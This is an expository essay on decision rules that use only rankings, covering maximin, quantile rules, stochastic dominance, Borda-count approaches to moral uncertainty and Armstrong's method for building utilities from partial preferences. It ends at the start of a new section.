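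Using probabilities removes this dependence. The chooser prefers the act that is less likely to yield the worst outcome. If the chances are equal, she compares the chances of the second-worst outcome, and so on. The chances of the worst outcome, x3, are 0.25 for f, 0.35 for g and 0.40 for h, so she prefers f to g and g to h.

Lehmann (2001), in *Expected Qualitative Utility Maximization*, shows that a version of maximin is a kind of expected utility with infinitesimal numbers. The worst outcome gets utility −1, the next worst −ε, the next −ε² and so on, where ε is positive but smaller than every ordinary positive number. Lehmann's chooser compares the worst possible outcomes and, if they are the same, their probabilities. If she also counts infinitesimal differences, she follows leximin all the way up the ranking. Under leximin, any difference in the chance of the worst outcome outweighs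 all differences in the chances of better outcomes, so Jill would still refuse the one-in-a-billion risk.

### A common scale for likelihood and value

The cautious rule described earlier is a less extreme form of maximin that Didier Dubois and Henri Prade proposed in the 1990s. It uses degrees of plausibility instead of probabilities. In each state, it takes the larger of the outcome's utility and one minus the state's plausibility, then scores the act by the smallest of these values. An optimistic version takes the smaller of utility and plausibility in each state and scores the act by the largest of these values.

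Both rules compare utilities with plausibilities, so they satisfy relabelling invariance only if the chooser relabels the two scales together. She therefore needs a single ranking that covers both outcomes and degrees of plausibility, and it is unclear what would make a partial cure rank above or below the implausibility of rain.

The other drawback is that many acts tie. Suppose a mishap has plausibility 0.5 and everything going to plan has plausibility 1. Any outcome of the mishap with a utility below 0.5 then counts as 0.5. Consider two acts that both yield 0.9 if everything goes to plan. If a mishap leads to a bruise (utility 0.4) under one act and death (utility 0) under the other, both acts score 0.5. With ten outcomes and ten states, there are ten billion possible acts but at most twenty scores, because every score is either the utility of some outcome or one minus the plausibility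 of some state. Dubois and Fargier (2003), in *Qualitative decision rules under uncertainty*, list this lack of discrimination among the main defects of such rules.

Giang and Shenoy (2001), in *A Comparison of Axiomatic Approaches to Qualitative Decision Making Using Possibility Theory*, raise a further difficulty. In expected utility theory, a person's utility function captures her dislike of risk, and the theory itself is neutral. In qualitative possibility theory, she has to adopt either a pessimistic theory or an optimistic one, and it isn't obvious how she should choose if she is unsure of her own attitude to risk.

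### The median and other quantiles

Quantile rules use ordinary probabilities and need no common scale. The chooser arranges each act's possible outcomes from worst to best along a line from 0 to 1, giving each outcome a length equal to its probability. The τ-quantile is the outcome at point τ. She fixes τ in advance and prefers the act with the better outcome at that point. At τ = 0.5 she compares medians, at τ = 0 she compares the worst possible outcomes (maximin), and at τ = 1 she compares the best.

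f, g and h all have median x2, so a median chooser ranks them equally. At τ = 0.30, f still gives x2 because its chance of x3 is only 0.25, while g and h give x3, so a chooser who uses that quantile prefers f.

Charles Manski proposed quantile rules in 1988. *Statistical Decision Theory Respecting Stochastic Dominance* (2023) summarises how he contrasted them with expected utility. Relabelling utilities in any way that preserves their order can change a ranking of acts by expected utility, but not a ranking by quantiles. Expected utility represents a person's attitude to risk by the shape of her utility function, while a quantile rule uses τ, with lower values meaning more caution. Quantiles also exist when extreme outcomes are so large, and so probable, that expected utility is undefined. Rostek adds that quantile rules suit outcomes that come in ordered categories, such as letter grades,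 because any assignment of utilities to them would be arbitrary. In 2019 Luciano de Castro and Antonio Galvao extended the approach to choices made over time.

Christopher Chambers gave a strong argument for these rules in 2009. He showed that if a rule assigns every act a value, satisfies relabelling invariance and never values an act below one that it dominates, then it is essentially a quantile rule. The simplest case is a gamble between High and Low. If the rule valued this gamble at an outcome strictly between them, some increasing relabelling would move that outcome while leaving High and Low in place. This would change the gamble's value without changing the gamble, which contradicts relabelling invariance. So the value must be High or Low. Because a greater chance of High can't lower the value, it must switch from Low to High at some cutoff probability, which fixes τ. The result doesn't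 apply to leximin, which doesn't give acts values of this kind. Under leximin, an even gamble between High and Low is better than Low but worse than every outcome above Low, so no sure outcome is exactly as good as the gamble.

The switch from Low to High is also the main weakness of quantile rules. Suppose Jill learns that drug B has a 51% chance of being the drug that cures and a 49% chance of being the one that kills. The median outcome of drug B is now a complete cure, and that of drug A is partial relief, so a median chooser prescribes drug B. The Stanford entry gives a complete cure a utility of 100, partial relief 90 and death −100, so drug B has an expected utility of 2, against 90 for drug A, and Jill should prescribe drug B only if its chance of being the cure exceeds 95%. The median chooser is also indifferent between drug B and a drug that is certain to cure.

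A lower τ makes the chooser more cautious, but by the same amount whether the stakes are large or small. If a gamble could turn out either better or worse than a sure alternative, she accepts it exactly when the chance of the worse outcome is below τ. At τ = 0.05, she would accept a 4% chance of death for a 96% chance of completely clearing up a rash. She would also refuse a gamble with a 6% chance of a slightly worse lunch and a 94% chance of a much better one.

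No utility scale could justify such a policy. The median chooser takes a gamble between x1 and x3 over a sure x2 only when x1 is more likely than not, as if the utility of x2 were halfway between those of x1 and x3. She treats gambles between x1 and x4 the same way, so the utility of x2 would also have to be halfway between those of x1 and x4, which is possible only if x3 and x4 have the same utility. Rostek accepts that quantile rules are unsuitable where the spread of outcomes matters.

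Quantile rules can also recommend different options before and after the chooser learns something. In the next table, outcomes are ranked from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), and a fair die determines the state.

| Die | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act a | 1 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Act b | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

If she learns that the roll was 3 or lower, the medians are 5 for a and 4 for b, so she prefers a. If she learns that it was 4 or higher, the medians are 3 for a and 2 for b, so she again prefers a. But if she learns nothing, the medians are 3 for a and 4 for b, so she prefers b.

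This violates the sure-thing principle in its original sense. *The Sure-Thing Principle* (Baccelli and Hartmann 2023) explains that Savage introduced the principle as an informal dominance condition to motivate his formal axiom, which says that outcomes shared by two acts don't affect the choice between them. Maximin violates only the formal axiom. It ranks two acts equally if they share their worst outcome in one state, however much they differ in other states. But it satisfies the informal condition, because an act with a better worst outcome both when an event happens and when it doesn't also has a better worst outcome overall.

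### Stochastic dominance

First-order stochastic dominance compares whole distributions rather than a single point of each. One act dominates another if, for every outcome x, the first is at least as likely as the second to yield something at least as good as x, and for some x it is more likely. Act f dominates act h in this way, as the earlier comparison showed.

Dominance is equivalent to agreement among all the utility scales that fit the ranking. The earlier formula for the difference in expected utility between f and h can be rewritten as

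0.05 × (u1 − u2) + 0.15 × (u2 − u3).

Each gap between neighbouring outcomes is multiplied by the difference in the chance of an outcome above that gap. The gaps are positive on every scale, so if no multiplier is negative and at least one is positive, f has the higher expected value on every scale. If one multiplier were negative, a scale with a large enough gap there would reverse this. The multipliers for g and h have different signs because h is more likely to yield x1 (0.35 against 0.25) but g is more likely to yield at least x2 (0.65 against 0.60), so neither act dominates.

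*Exceeding Expectations* (Tarsney 2018) illustrates the case for dominance with two tickets on a fair coin. One pays $1 on heads and the other pays $2 on tails, so neither is better in both states. But because heads and tails are equally likely, moving the $2 prize from tails to heads doesn't change the second ticket's chance of paying. After the move, it does at least as well as the first ticket in both states. Anyone who cares only about the prizes and their probabilities should therefore take the second ticket. Most serious rivals to expected utility also forbid choosing a dominated act.

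The dominance principle works for moral views that only rank options, without saying how much better one is than another. Suppose one option has a 0.3 chance of the lowest of three moral ranks and a 0.7 chance of the middle one, while another has a 0.7 chance of the middle rank and a 0.3 chance of the highest. The second option dominates. The principle can also help with partial rankings. If a person can't compare two more people learning to read with two more people reaching sixty, a coin toss between those outcomes is still better with a small benefit added to each.

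However, dominance leaves many acts unranked. It can't rank Fair for certain against a gamble between Good and Bad unless one of the gamble's outcomes has probability zero. Even if all lives count equally and nothing else matters, it doesn't rank a 0.5 chance of saving 1,000 lives above a 0.51 chance of saving ten. Tarsney nonetheless proposes that an option is rationally permissible exactly when no available option dominates it. As stated, this would allow Jill to prescribe the drug with an even chance of killing her patient. In *Infinite Ethics 101*, Sempere (2022) finds it absurd to leave such comparisons undefined and would keep dominance as a backup when expected values fail.

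### Which of Savage's axioms each rule breaks

A complete rule that satisfies all of Savage's axioms is expected utility, which depends on how much better one outcome is than another. So every rule based on a ranking alone must break at least one axiom. The table leaves out the axiom that some outcome is better than another, because every rule satisfies it. "Improvements count" means a better outcome in any state the chooser considers possible makes an act better. "Same odds for any prize" means her choice between bets on two events doesn't depend on the size of the prize. "Small changes" means that if she prefers act f to act g, changing either act's outcome on a sufficiently unlikely event doesn't alter that preference.

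| Rule | Complete and transitive | Sure-thing axiom | Improvements count | Same odds for any prize | Small changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likely dominance | breaks | keeps | keeps | keeps | keeps |
| Maximin | keeps | breaks | breaks | keeps | breaks |
| Leximin with probabilities | keeps | keeps | keeps | keeps | breaks |
| Cautious plausibility rule | keeps | breaks | breaks | breaks | breaks |
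| Median | keeps | breaks | breaks | keeps | breaks |
| Stochastic dominance | breaks (incomplete) | keeps | keeps | keeps | breaks |

The entries for the median match Rostek's finding that a median chooser satisfies Savage's ordering axiom but not the stronger conditions that theorists normally use to derive probabilities from choices. For example, a median chooser is indifferent between betting on an event of probability 0.3 and one of probability 0.2, because she will probably lose either bet. Her bets therefore don't show which event she considers more likely, so Rostek had to find another way to recover her beliefs from her choices.

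Leximin breaks only the last axiom. A leximin chooser prefers Good to Fair, but switches to Fair if Good is changed to Bad on an event with probability one in a billion. Stochastic dominance breaks the same axiom less drastically, because the change leaves the two acts unranked instead of reversing the preference.

### Can background uncertainty fill in the missing comparisons?

Tarsney defends dominance by arguing that people are rarely uncertain only about the gamble in front of them. Suppose an option will either save two lives or cause one death, with equal probability, and the alternative is to do nothing. If we consider only these payoffs, neither option dominates. But suppose the chooser cares about the total value in the world, measured in lives, and doesn't know how much value there is apart from the payoff of her choice. Tarsney calls this other value the background payoff, and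 assumes that it is independent of what she does and adds to the payoff of her option.

For any total T, the gamble raises the world's total from below T to at least T if it succeeds and the background payoff is below T by no more than two. It lowers the total from at least T to below T if it fails and the background payoff is less than one above T. Success and failure are equally likely, so the gamble gives a better chance of reaching T whenever the background payoff is more likely to lie in the two units below T than in the one unit above it. If that is true for every T, the gamble dominates doing nothing.

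It is true for every T if the probability density of the background payoff never changes by more than a factor of two over a distance of three lives. A wide distribution meets this condition if its tails fall off no faster than exponentially, but a normal distribution doesn't because its tails fall off too fast.

Tarsney calculates how much this settles, using an exponential-tailed distribution that puts 95% of its probability within 500 lives of its centre. In one example, an option causes one death with probability 0.5 and saves two lives with probability p. It has a higher expected value than doing nothing when p exceeds 0.25, and it dominates doing nothing when p exceeds about 0.2523. If the possible benefit is 2,000 lives instead of two, the thresholds are 0.00025 and about 0.0030, so dominance requires a probability about twelve times as high. Dominance therefore almost reproduces expected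 value for ordinary gambles, but it leaves more freedom when the expected value depends on a small chance of an enormous benefit. Tarsney considers this freedom an advantage, because many people doubt that reason requires them to give up a likely good for a tiny chance of an enormous one.

Pomatto, Strack and Tamuz (2018), in *Stochastic Dominance Under Independent Noise*, independently proved that whenever one gamble has a higher mean than another, some independent background risk, added to both, makes the first dominate the second. *Background risk and small-stakes risk aversion* (2020) applies this result to people with uncertain wealth, assuming only that they accept a gamble whenever accepting it dominates refusing it.

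These results leave open whether real uncertainty is wide enough and has the right tails. Tarsney argues that it meets both conditions for anyone who gives weight to the total value in the universe. Nobody knows an upper limit on the universe's size or on the number of beings in it whose welfare matters. And a person who gives any credence to a distribution with exponential or heavier tails has such tails in her overall distribution, because the heaviest tail accounts for nearly all the probability of sufficiently extreme values.

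The main objection is that this makes a decision depend on irrelevant facts. Whether someone must take a risk with lives here would depend on how uncertain she is about beings in distant galaxies whom she can never affect. Tarsney answers with the case of Methuselah, the only sentient being who will ever exist. He can have 100 years of happy life for certain, or a 10% chance of 1,500 happy years and a 90% chance of none. Either choice seems reasonable. Now suppose that, whichever he chooses, a box will later add a random number of happy or unhappy years, drawn from a very wide distribution. He can no longer guarantee himself 100 good years, and the gamble gives him a better chance of reaching any given total. It seems clear that he should take it. Tarsney argues that, for a utilitarian, the unknown welfare of distant beings plays the same role as the box.

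The reply works well for people who care about a single total, but it is weaker for someone like Jill, who may care about her patient in a way that distant happiness can't make up for. Tarsney extends the argument to people with several kinds of reasons by assuming that the reasons for an option add up to one overall strength. But someone who doubts that her reasons to protect a patient can be added to the value of distant lives will doubt this premise too.

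The argument also needs more than a short ranking of outcomes. Stochastic dominance uses only order, but the calculations above add lives to a background measured in the same unit. Tarsney points out that a sufficiently rich ranking of combinations can provide the scale this requires. If saving two lives against one background is exactly as good as saving none against a better background, the difference between the backgrounds measures the value of the two lives. This derives the scale from trade-offs, much as von Neumann and Morgenstern derived one from gambles. A patient who can rank only Good, Fair and Bad has no such combinations to compare, so background uncertainty can't help her decide about the operation.

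## Turning places in a ranking into scores

The most direct way to turn a ranking into numbers is to give each option one point for every option ranked below it. With three options, the best gets 2 points, the middle one 1 and the worst 0. Jean-Charles de Borda proposed this method for elections in 1781. Each voter ranks the candidates, and the candidate with the most points across all voters wins.

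Philosophers have revived the Borda count as a response to moral uncertainty, which is uncertainty about which moral theory is correct. Medians and stochastic dominance don't fit this problem because they require a single ranking of all possible outcomes. A person unsure whether Kant or the utilitarians were right may know exactly what each option will lead to, but she has a separate ranking for each theory. If she has no way to compare second place under one theory with first place under the other, she can't rank all the possibilities from worst to best and find the median.

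### Scoring options under several moral theories

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, use "choiceworthiness" for the strength of the reasons to choose an option. They think a person should maximise expected choiceworthiness, just as she would expected utility, if every theory gives choiceworthiness a magnitude and those magnitudes are comparable between theories. But some theories seem only to rank options. Their example is Kant's ethics, on which murder is worse than lying and lying is worse than failing to help someone in need. They doubt that it makes sense, even roughly, to ask whether the first gap is larger than the second. The standard gamble may not help either, because a theory built to match common-sense judgments can violate the axioms the method relies on.

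For theories of this kind, they recommend a weighted Borda count. An option's Borda score under a theory is the number of options ranked below it minus the number ranked above it. The chooser multiplies this score by her credence in the theory (her degree of belief in it, from 0 to 1), adds up each option's results across the theories, and picks the option with the highest total.

Subtracting the number of options above matters only when a theory has ties. It makes every theory's scores add up to zero, so ties don't change a theory's total. Without ties, counting only the options below is simpler and gives the same order. For example, *Will MacAskill on Normative Uncertainty* describes someone with a credence of 0.8 in Kantianism, which ranks three options A, B, C, and 0.2 in contractualism, which ranks them C, B, A. Option A scores 0.8 × 2 = 1.6, B scores 0.8 + 0.2 = 1, and C scores 0.2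 × 2 = 0.4.

The theories take the place of voters here. *Impartial Ordinalism* (Nehring 2023) describes a similar problem for a person who knows only how her possible future selves would rank the options. For her, combining the rankings is a question of rational choice rather than fairness between people.

### Why not follow the most likely theory?

A simpler policy, called My Favourite Theory, is to act on whichever theory has the highest credence. A similar policy, My Favourite Option, is to choose the option most likely to be best. MacAskill and his coauthors use the case of Julia to reject both. Julia is a judge who is confident that a murder defendant is innocent. If she acquits him, a crowd outside will riot and people will die. She can convict him (A), order a retrial, which makes a riot much less likely (B), or acquit him (C).

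| Theory | Credence | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|---|
| A form of utilitarianism | 0.35 | A, B, C |
| A form of common-sense morality | 0.34 | B, C, A |
| A deontological theory | 0.31 | C, B, A |

Under both policies, Julia should convict a man she thinks is innocent, because A has a 0.35 chance of being the best option and B has only 0.34. Yet she is certain that B is at least second best, while A has a 0.65 chance of being the worst. A difference of one percentage point in credence seems a poor reason to ignore how the options rank below first place. The Borda scores are 1.34 for B, 0.96 for C and 0.70 for A.

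Majority voting also selects B, which has more credence behind it than either A or C in a head-to-head comparison. But as with likely dominance, majorities can form a cycle. In another of the book's cases, a manager chooses among three job applicants. He has a credence of 0.3 in a view that ranks them A, B, C, 0.3 in one ranking them B, C, A, and 0.4 in one ranking them C, A, B. Majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. The Borda scores are 1.1 for C, 1.0 for A and 0.9 for B, so C wins.

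Some voting methods select the majority winner when there is one and use a further rule for cycles. One of them, the Simpson–Kramer method, picks the option whose worst head-to-head defeat is smallest. MacAskill and colleagues reject all such methods because they violate Updating Consistency. Under this condition, if a theory and the chooser's method both rank one option above another, raising her credence in that theory should not reverse the method's ranking.

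In the paper's example, a military commander has four options and credences in five theories. She then hears new arguments for the theory in the last row.

| Ranking, best first | Credence before | Credence after |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 5/16 | 5/20 |
| D, A, B, C | 3/16 | 3/20 |
| D, A, C, B | 3/16 | 3/20 |
| B, C, D, A | 4/16 | 4/20 |
| C, D, B, A | 1/16 | 5/20 |

Before the update, the Simpson–Kramer method selects D because its worst defeat, by 4/16, is smaller than any other option's. Afterwards it selects B, whose worst defeat is by 2/20, even though the theory that gained credence ranks D above B. The Borda rule switches from A, which that theory ranks last, to D. Hervé Moulin proved in 1988 that every method that always selects a majority winner has the same defect as the Simpson–Kramer method. Methods that give a fixed number of points for each place, including the Borda rule,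 avoid it.

### Clones

The Borda rule has a defect of its own, which appears with only two options. Suppose a person has a credence of 0.6 in a theory that ranks A over B, and 0.4 in one that ranks B over A. Option A wins by 0.6 to 0.4. She then notices a third option, B′, which is almost identical to B and comes just below it in both rankings. The first theory now ranks the options A, B, B′, and the second ranks them B, B′, A.

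| Option | Two options | With B′ added |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.4 |
| B′ | – | 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 |

Option B now wins, although both theories still rank A and B as they did before and nobody would choose B′. An option like B′ is called a clone. B gains a full point because it beats its clone under both theories, while A gains only 0.6 because it beats the clone under just one. If the chooser instead adds a slightly worse copy of A, A's lead grows.

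A clone can also hurt the option it copies. The philosopher Graham Oddie raised this problem with an example in which Sophie sees a runaway train heading towards five people. She can do nothing (A), flip a switch that diverts the train towards one person (B), or push a large man onto the track to stop it (C). Her credence is 0.4 in utilitarianism, which ranks the options B, C, A; 0.3 in a simple Kantian view, which ranks A first and B and C equal; and 0.3 in a more sophisticated Kantian view, which ranks them A, B, C. Under the full definition of the score, which allows for ties, B gets 0.5, A gets 0.4 and C gets −0.9.

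Then Sophie finds that the switch can move either left or right, with the same effect. If these count as two options, each still scores 0.5, but A, doing nothing, rises to 0.6 and wins. A gains because 0.6 of her credence is in theories that rank doing nothing above flipping the switch, and that comparison now counts twice. So whether she should divert the train seems to depend on how many ways the switch can move.

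Voting theorists have studied clones for decades, partly because a political party could gain by nominating extra candidates. A person weighing moral theories has no such opponents, but she still needs to decide which options to list. For example, she could list moving her hand left and moving it right as separate options, and do the same for moving it fast and moving it slowly.

### Giving options sizes

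MacAskill and his coauthors answer with a measure over the space of options, which assigns each option a size so that all the sizes add up to 1. If one option splits into two, its size is divided between them. An option's Borda score is then the total size of the options below it minus the total size of those above it.

Suppose Sophie's three original options each have size 1/3. Doing nothing scores about 0.13 and flipping the switch about 0.17. If she divides the option of flipping the switch into left and right, the scores stay the same, whether each gets size 1/6 or the 1/3 is divided unevenly. The measure also lets the rule handle infinitely many options, because their sizes can still add up to 1.

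This remedy works for perfect clones, which tie under every theory. It does not fully work for B′, which is slightly worse than B. Suppose A has size 1/2, and B and B′ have size 1/4 each. Then A scores 0.6 × 1/2 − 0.4 × 1/2 = 0.1, and B scores 0.6 × (1/4 − 1/2) + 0.4 × (1/4 + 1/2) = 0.15, so B still wins. B gains points for ranking above B′, and A wins only if B′ has a size below 0.2. So even after the chooser has decided that B and B′ should share half the total, the result depends on how that half is divided between them.

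Christian Tarsney doubts that there is any natural way to set these sizes. He objects that the rule would probably still depend on morally unimportant facts about the situation. Sophie might give every distinguishable bodily movement the same size, but then the layout of the control box would affect what she should do. She could instead group movements that are morally alike, but she is uncertain about morality, and her theories may disagree about which differences matter.

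One could also derive the sizes from the rankings by giving each option a size equal to the total credence of the theories that rank it first. A then has size 0.6, B has 0.4 and B′ has 0, so A wins. But an option that no theory ranks first always has size 0, so it adds nothing to the scores of the options that beat it, even if it is very different from every other option.

Tarsney's proposal uses majorities instead of points. It rules out an option only if another option "covers" it, a term from voting theory. Roughly, one option covers another if it beats it head to head and does at least as well against every other option. With A, B and B′, A covers both of the others, so it wins with or without the clone. For the manager with three applicants, no applicant covers another, so he may hire any of them. The Borda rule gives him a definite answer, but it does so by counting places.

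### Options that come and go

Clones are an extreme case of how the Borda rule violates Arrow's requirement that the ranking of two options depend only on how they compare with each other. In the hiring case, theories with a total credence of 0.6 rank B above C, so under the rule the manager should hire B if applicant A withdraws. If A stays, he should hire C, even though A would not get the job either way.

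The manager could prevent a withdrawal from affecting anyone's score by scoring each applicant against all conceivable options instead of only those available. But he would have to know where each applicant ranks among all those options, which is not feasible in practice. MacAskill and his coauthors tentatively prefer to score only the available options and accept the reversals. They do not think money pumps are a serious threat, and cite Arif Ahmed's argument that a person with cyclic preferences can avoid exploitation. Gustafsson (2022) replies in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* that even a very minimal form of backward reasoning defeats Ahmed's argument.

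Gustafsson and Torpman defended My Favourite Theory in 2014, partly because it seemed safe from money pumps. Separately, Gustafsson now argues that it can lead a person into a series of choices that is a mistake according to every theory she takes seriously, and that the Borda rule has the same problem.

In his example, a person has a credence of 0.5 in each of two theories, T1 and T2. She is about to hear an argument that will raise her credence in one of them, say to 0.6, but she does not know which. The argument also determines which choice she will face. In either case she can go up or down, and the options have these values.

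| | Up | Down |
|---|---|---|
| If the argument supports T1 | 5 under T1, 1 under T2 | 4 under both |
| If the argument supports T2 | 1 under T1, 5 under T2 | 4 under both |

With two theories and two options, the Borda rule always follows the theory with more credence, so she goes up whatever she hears. If T1 is true, the argument has a 0.6 chance of supporting it, and the expected value of always going up is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4. Always going down is worth 4. By symmetry, the figures are the same if T2 is true. So before hearing the argument, she can see that always going up is worse than always going down, whichever theory is true. This doesn't require comparing the units of T1 with those of T2, because each expected value assumes that a particular theory is true.

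Gustafsson also constructs a longer example without the odd link between what she hears and the choice she faces, so the link is not essential. But he assumes that each theory measures value on a cardinal scale. If T1 only ranked the three outcomes, it would not imply that always going down is better, because always going up has a 0.6 chance of the best outcome. In this example, his argument counts against applying the Borda rule to cardinal theories. MacAskill and his coauthors already advise against doing that, and instead rescale such theories' values so that each theory has the same variance. Gustafsson argues that this method has the same problem.

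### Are the scores really magnitudes?

Tarsney's other objection to the Borda rule is that it seems to implicitly turn ordinal theories into cardinal ones. With three options, the scores are equally spaced, so anyone who uses them chooses as if the gap between first and second place were the same size as the gap between second and third.

MacAskill and colleagues reply that the scores are only a way of reaching a decision. To treat them as choiceworthiness, they write, "would be to pretend that ordinal theories are really cardinal". They support the scores with general conditions, including Updating Consistency and Cancellation, rather than with any claim about gaps. Cancellation requires that all the options be equally good choices if, for every pair of them, the chooser thinks each is equally likely to be the better one. H. P. Young showed in 1974 that the Borda rule is the only method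 of awarding points by place that satisfies the corresponding condition for elections.

But Cancellation produces the equal spacing in a questionable way. Suppose a person has a credence of 0.5 in a theory that ranks three options A, B, C, and 0.5 in one that ranks them C, B, A. Under Cancellation all three options tie. Someone might reasonably prefer B, because neither theory ranks it last. MacAskill and his coauthors regard this as a kind of risk aversion. They argue that if a person should be neutral about risk when theories have magnitudes, she should be neutral here too.

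Neutrality about risk normally means caring only about the average of some quantity, but here there is no quantity to average. The patient seemed indifferent between Fair and the even gamble because of the same equal spacing between scores. Calling the patient neutral about risk doesn't establish how far apart the outcomes are.

### Combining rankings with magnitudes

Most people who are uncertain about morality give some credence to both ordinal and cardinal theories. Tarsney calls this the problem of structural diversity in *Vive la Différence?* and argues that theories vary much more than this division suggests. An extreme libertarian theory might only divide acts into permissible and impermissible. Other theories might allow infinite values, or several kinds of value that can't be compared with each other.

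Tarsney considers three responses. The chooser could add structure to the theories that have less, remove it from those that have more, or combine similar theories first and merge the results in stages. He finds serious drawbacks in all three, but tentatively defends working in stages as the least bad.

MacAskill and his coauthors give an example of what can go wrong when theories are combined in stages. A person has a credence of 4/9 in an ordinal theory that ranks A above B and B above C. She has 2/9 in a theory that values A, B and C at 20, 10 and 0, and 3/9 in one that values them at 0, 10 and 20. If she first combines the last two, which share a common scale, the result ranks C above B and B above A, with a total weight of 5/9. This outweighs the ordinal theory, so C wins. If she then gives up the theory that values A at 20, the ordinal theory has 4/7 of her credence and the remaining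 one has 3/7. A now wins, even though the theory she gave up also ranked A first.

To avoid this, they tentatively recommend that the chooser use a single step, rescaling Borda scores and cardinal values to have the same variance and then taking a weighted average. That keeps A in first place both times. But it also adds places in a ranking to real magnitudes, which makes the objection about hidden cardinality harder to set aside.

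Carr's *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons* treats this combination as the central difficulty. Her "easy problem" is how to compare the units of two theories that both have magnitudes. Philosophers have offered several solutions, and Carr is fairly optimistic about it. The hard problem is how to take an average when one of the theories has no magnitudes. Using a voting rule for every theory discards information that matters in the cardinal theories. Scoring the ordinal theories by place attributes precise commitments to them that they don't have.

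Carr first questions whether anyone should believe a purely ordinal theory. Suppose a person can donate $5,000 to a malaria charity, donate $4,999, or bomb a school. A purely ordinal theory can put these in the right order, but it can't imply that donating $4,999 is only a little worse than donating $5,000 and that bombing a school is far worse. Carr finds that absurd, and thinks it more plausible that a good theory has some information about how much better one option is than another, though not enough to give every option an exact number.

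Her solution is to represent a theory by a set of choiceworthiness functions instead of one. The theory implies only what is true of every function in the set. A range of values across the set doesn't express uncertainty about a hidden true value, just as "17 to 56 degrees south" doesn't express uncertainty about the latitude of Chile. In the malaria case, every function might make the gap between the donations tiny compared with the gap between either donation and the bombing, though the exact ratio would vary between functions. The functions for a theory with precise magnitudes differ only in their zero and unit, while those for a purely ordinal theory include every spacing that fits its ranking.

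Someone using these sets does not have to invent any gaps, but gets very little guidance when the theories are purely ordinal. Carr accepts that the available decision rules would then be extremely permissive, ruling out an option only if some alternative is at least as good under every theory and better under at least one. Julia could convict, order a retrial or acquit, since each is best under one of her theories. If that seems too permissive, Carr suggests, either the decision rule is wrong or the theories were not purely ordinal to begin with. Julia's case supports the second explanation. A retrial looks like a good compromise partly because readers can guess how bad it would be, under each theory, compared with convicting an innocent man or causing a deadly riot.

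Côté (2023) argues in *There Is No Such Thing as Expected Moral Choice-Worthiness* that expected choiceworthiness is undefined even on minimal assumptions about what a moral theory is. Côté also argues that, on the same assumptions, any method of choosing under moral uncertainty must sometimes give pathological results. If this is right, the difficulties are not limited to ordinal theories or the Borda rule.

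### From partial rankings of worlds to utilities

Place-counting is also used outside voting. In 2019 Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, wanted to build a utility function from a person's scattered preferences. People seldom rank all possible worlds, but they do have limited preferences, such as preferring a world where more people are smiling, other things being equal. Armstrong represented each of these preferences as a partial ranking and gave a procedure for turning it into utilities.

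In the simplest case, the partial ranking consists of separate chains. Worlds within a chain are ranked from worst to best, and worlds in different chains are not compared. If a chain has n + 1 worlds, numbered from w₀ (worst) to wₙ (best), their utilities are

U(wₖ) = 2k − n.

The worlds in a chain of four get scores of −3, −1, 1 and 3, and those in a chain of three get −2, 0 and 2. A world that the preference doesn't compare with any other gets 0. Since wₖ has k worlds below it and n − k above it, 2k − n is its Borda score within the chain.

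For more complicated rankings, the procedure first merges any worlds that form a loop, treating them as equally good. It then draws a link between two worlds whenever one is better than the other and no third world lies between them. The utilities must respect the ranking, and within each connected group the gaps across the links must add up to twice the number of links. A further condition fixes the zero. Among the utilities that meet these conditions, the procedure chooses those that minimise the sum, over all links, of

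(U(better world) − U(worse world))².

Squaring penalises large gaps, so this spaces the worlds as evenly as the ranking allows. Suppose world a is the worst and d is the best. Worlds b, c and e lie between them, and e is better than c, but the person has no view on how b compares with c or e. There are five links, so the gaps must add up to 10, and the distance from a to d is 5 along either route. The utilities are −2.5 for a, about −0.83 for c, 0 for b, about 0.83 for e and 2.5 for d. The procedure places b above c and below e, although the person has no view on either comparison.

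A reader of Armstrong's proposal showed that it has a clone problem too. Suppose one chain of worlds rises from A through B and C to D, and another rises from X through Y to Z. D has utility 3 and Z has 2. Now add two near-copies of X, each differing from it by the position of a single atom and each very slightly worse than the one above it. The second chain now has five worlds instead of three, with utilities −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4. Adding the near-copies of X has raised Z's utility from 2 to 4, above D's, which is still 3.

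Armstrong replied that all comparisons within one partial preference are supposed to have the same strength. An extremely weak preference about atoms should therefore be a separate partial preference with a very low weight. The person would score the two chains as before, score X and its copies separately, multiply the second set of scores by a tiny number, and add them to the first. Z would stay at 2 and D at 3.

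The reader asked whether this only postponed the work until the preferences had to be combined, and Armstrong agreed that it did. The reply also depends on information that no ranking contains. A ranking shows that X is better than its copy but not by how much, so someone has to specify that the difference is tiny before the procedure can give it a small weight.

The reader had also suggested building strength into the formula by dividing each squared gap by the strength of that preference. Armstrong liked the idea. It makes the gaps within a chain proportional to the strengths, but it does not fix the example if the other conditions stay the same. The longer chain has four links, so its gaps must still add up to 8. If the links to the copies have almost no strength, nearly all of that 8 goes into the distance from X to Z, which was 4 before, and Z still ends up above D.

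Another reader pointed out a problem with chains that cover different kinds of worlds. A person might think that a world where everyone has enough food, water and shelter is better with more social connection. She might also think that if she lived in extreme poverty, she would rather be in a country with a good safety net. These preferences concern separate sets of worlds, so the procedure centres each chain on 0 and gives the desperately poor worlds the same average utility as the comfortable ones.

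Armstrong answered that the person should add a third preference, that extreme poverty is worse than having all needs met. This helps only if the third preference has enough weight. Suppose each chain has three worlds, so that the best poor world scores 2 and the worst comfortable one scores −2. The third preference ranks every comfortable world above every poor one, so it gives the comfortable worlds 1 and the poor ones −1. If all three preferences have equal weight, the best poor world scores 2 − 1 = 1 and the worst comfortable world scores −2 + 1 = −1. The comfortable world scores higher only if the third preference has more than twice the weight of each of the others. If each chain had eleven worlds, the third preference would need more than ten times the weight.

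Armstrong soon replaced this version with one that builds each chain from a single repeated change, such as removing one person from the world. The new version also rescales each chain so that the distance from the worst world to the best is always 1. Adding worlds can't lengthen a chain, but it still changes the gaps between the worlds already there. The gap between X and Z is 1 when the chain contains only X, Y and Z, but it falls to a half when two near-copies are added below X.

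## How the answer depends on the way worlds are grouped

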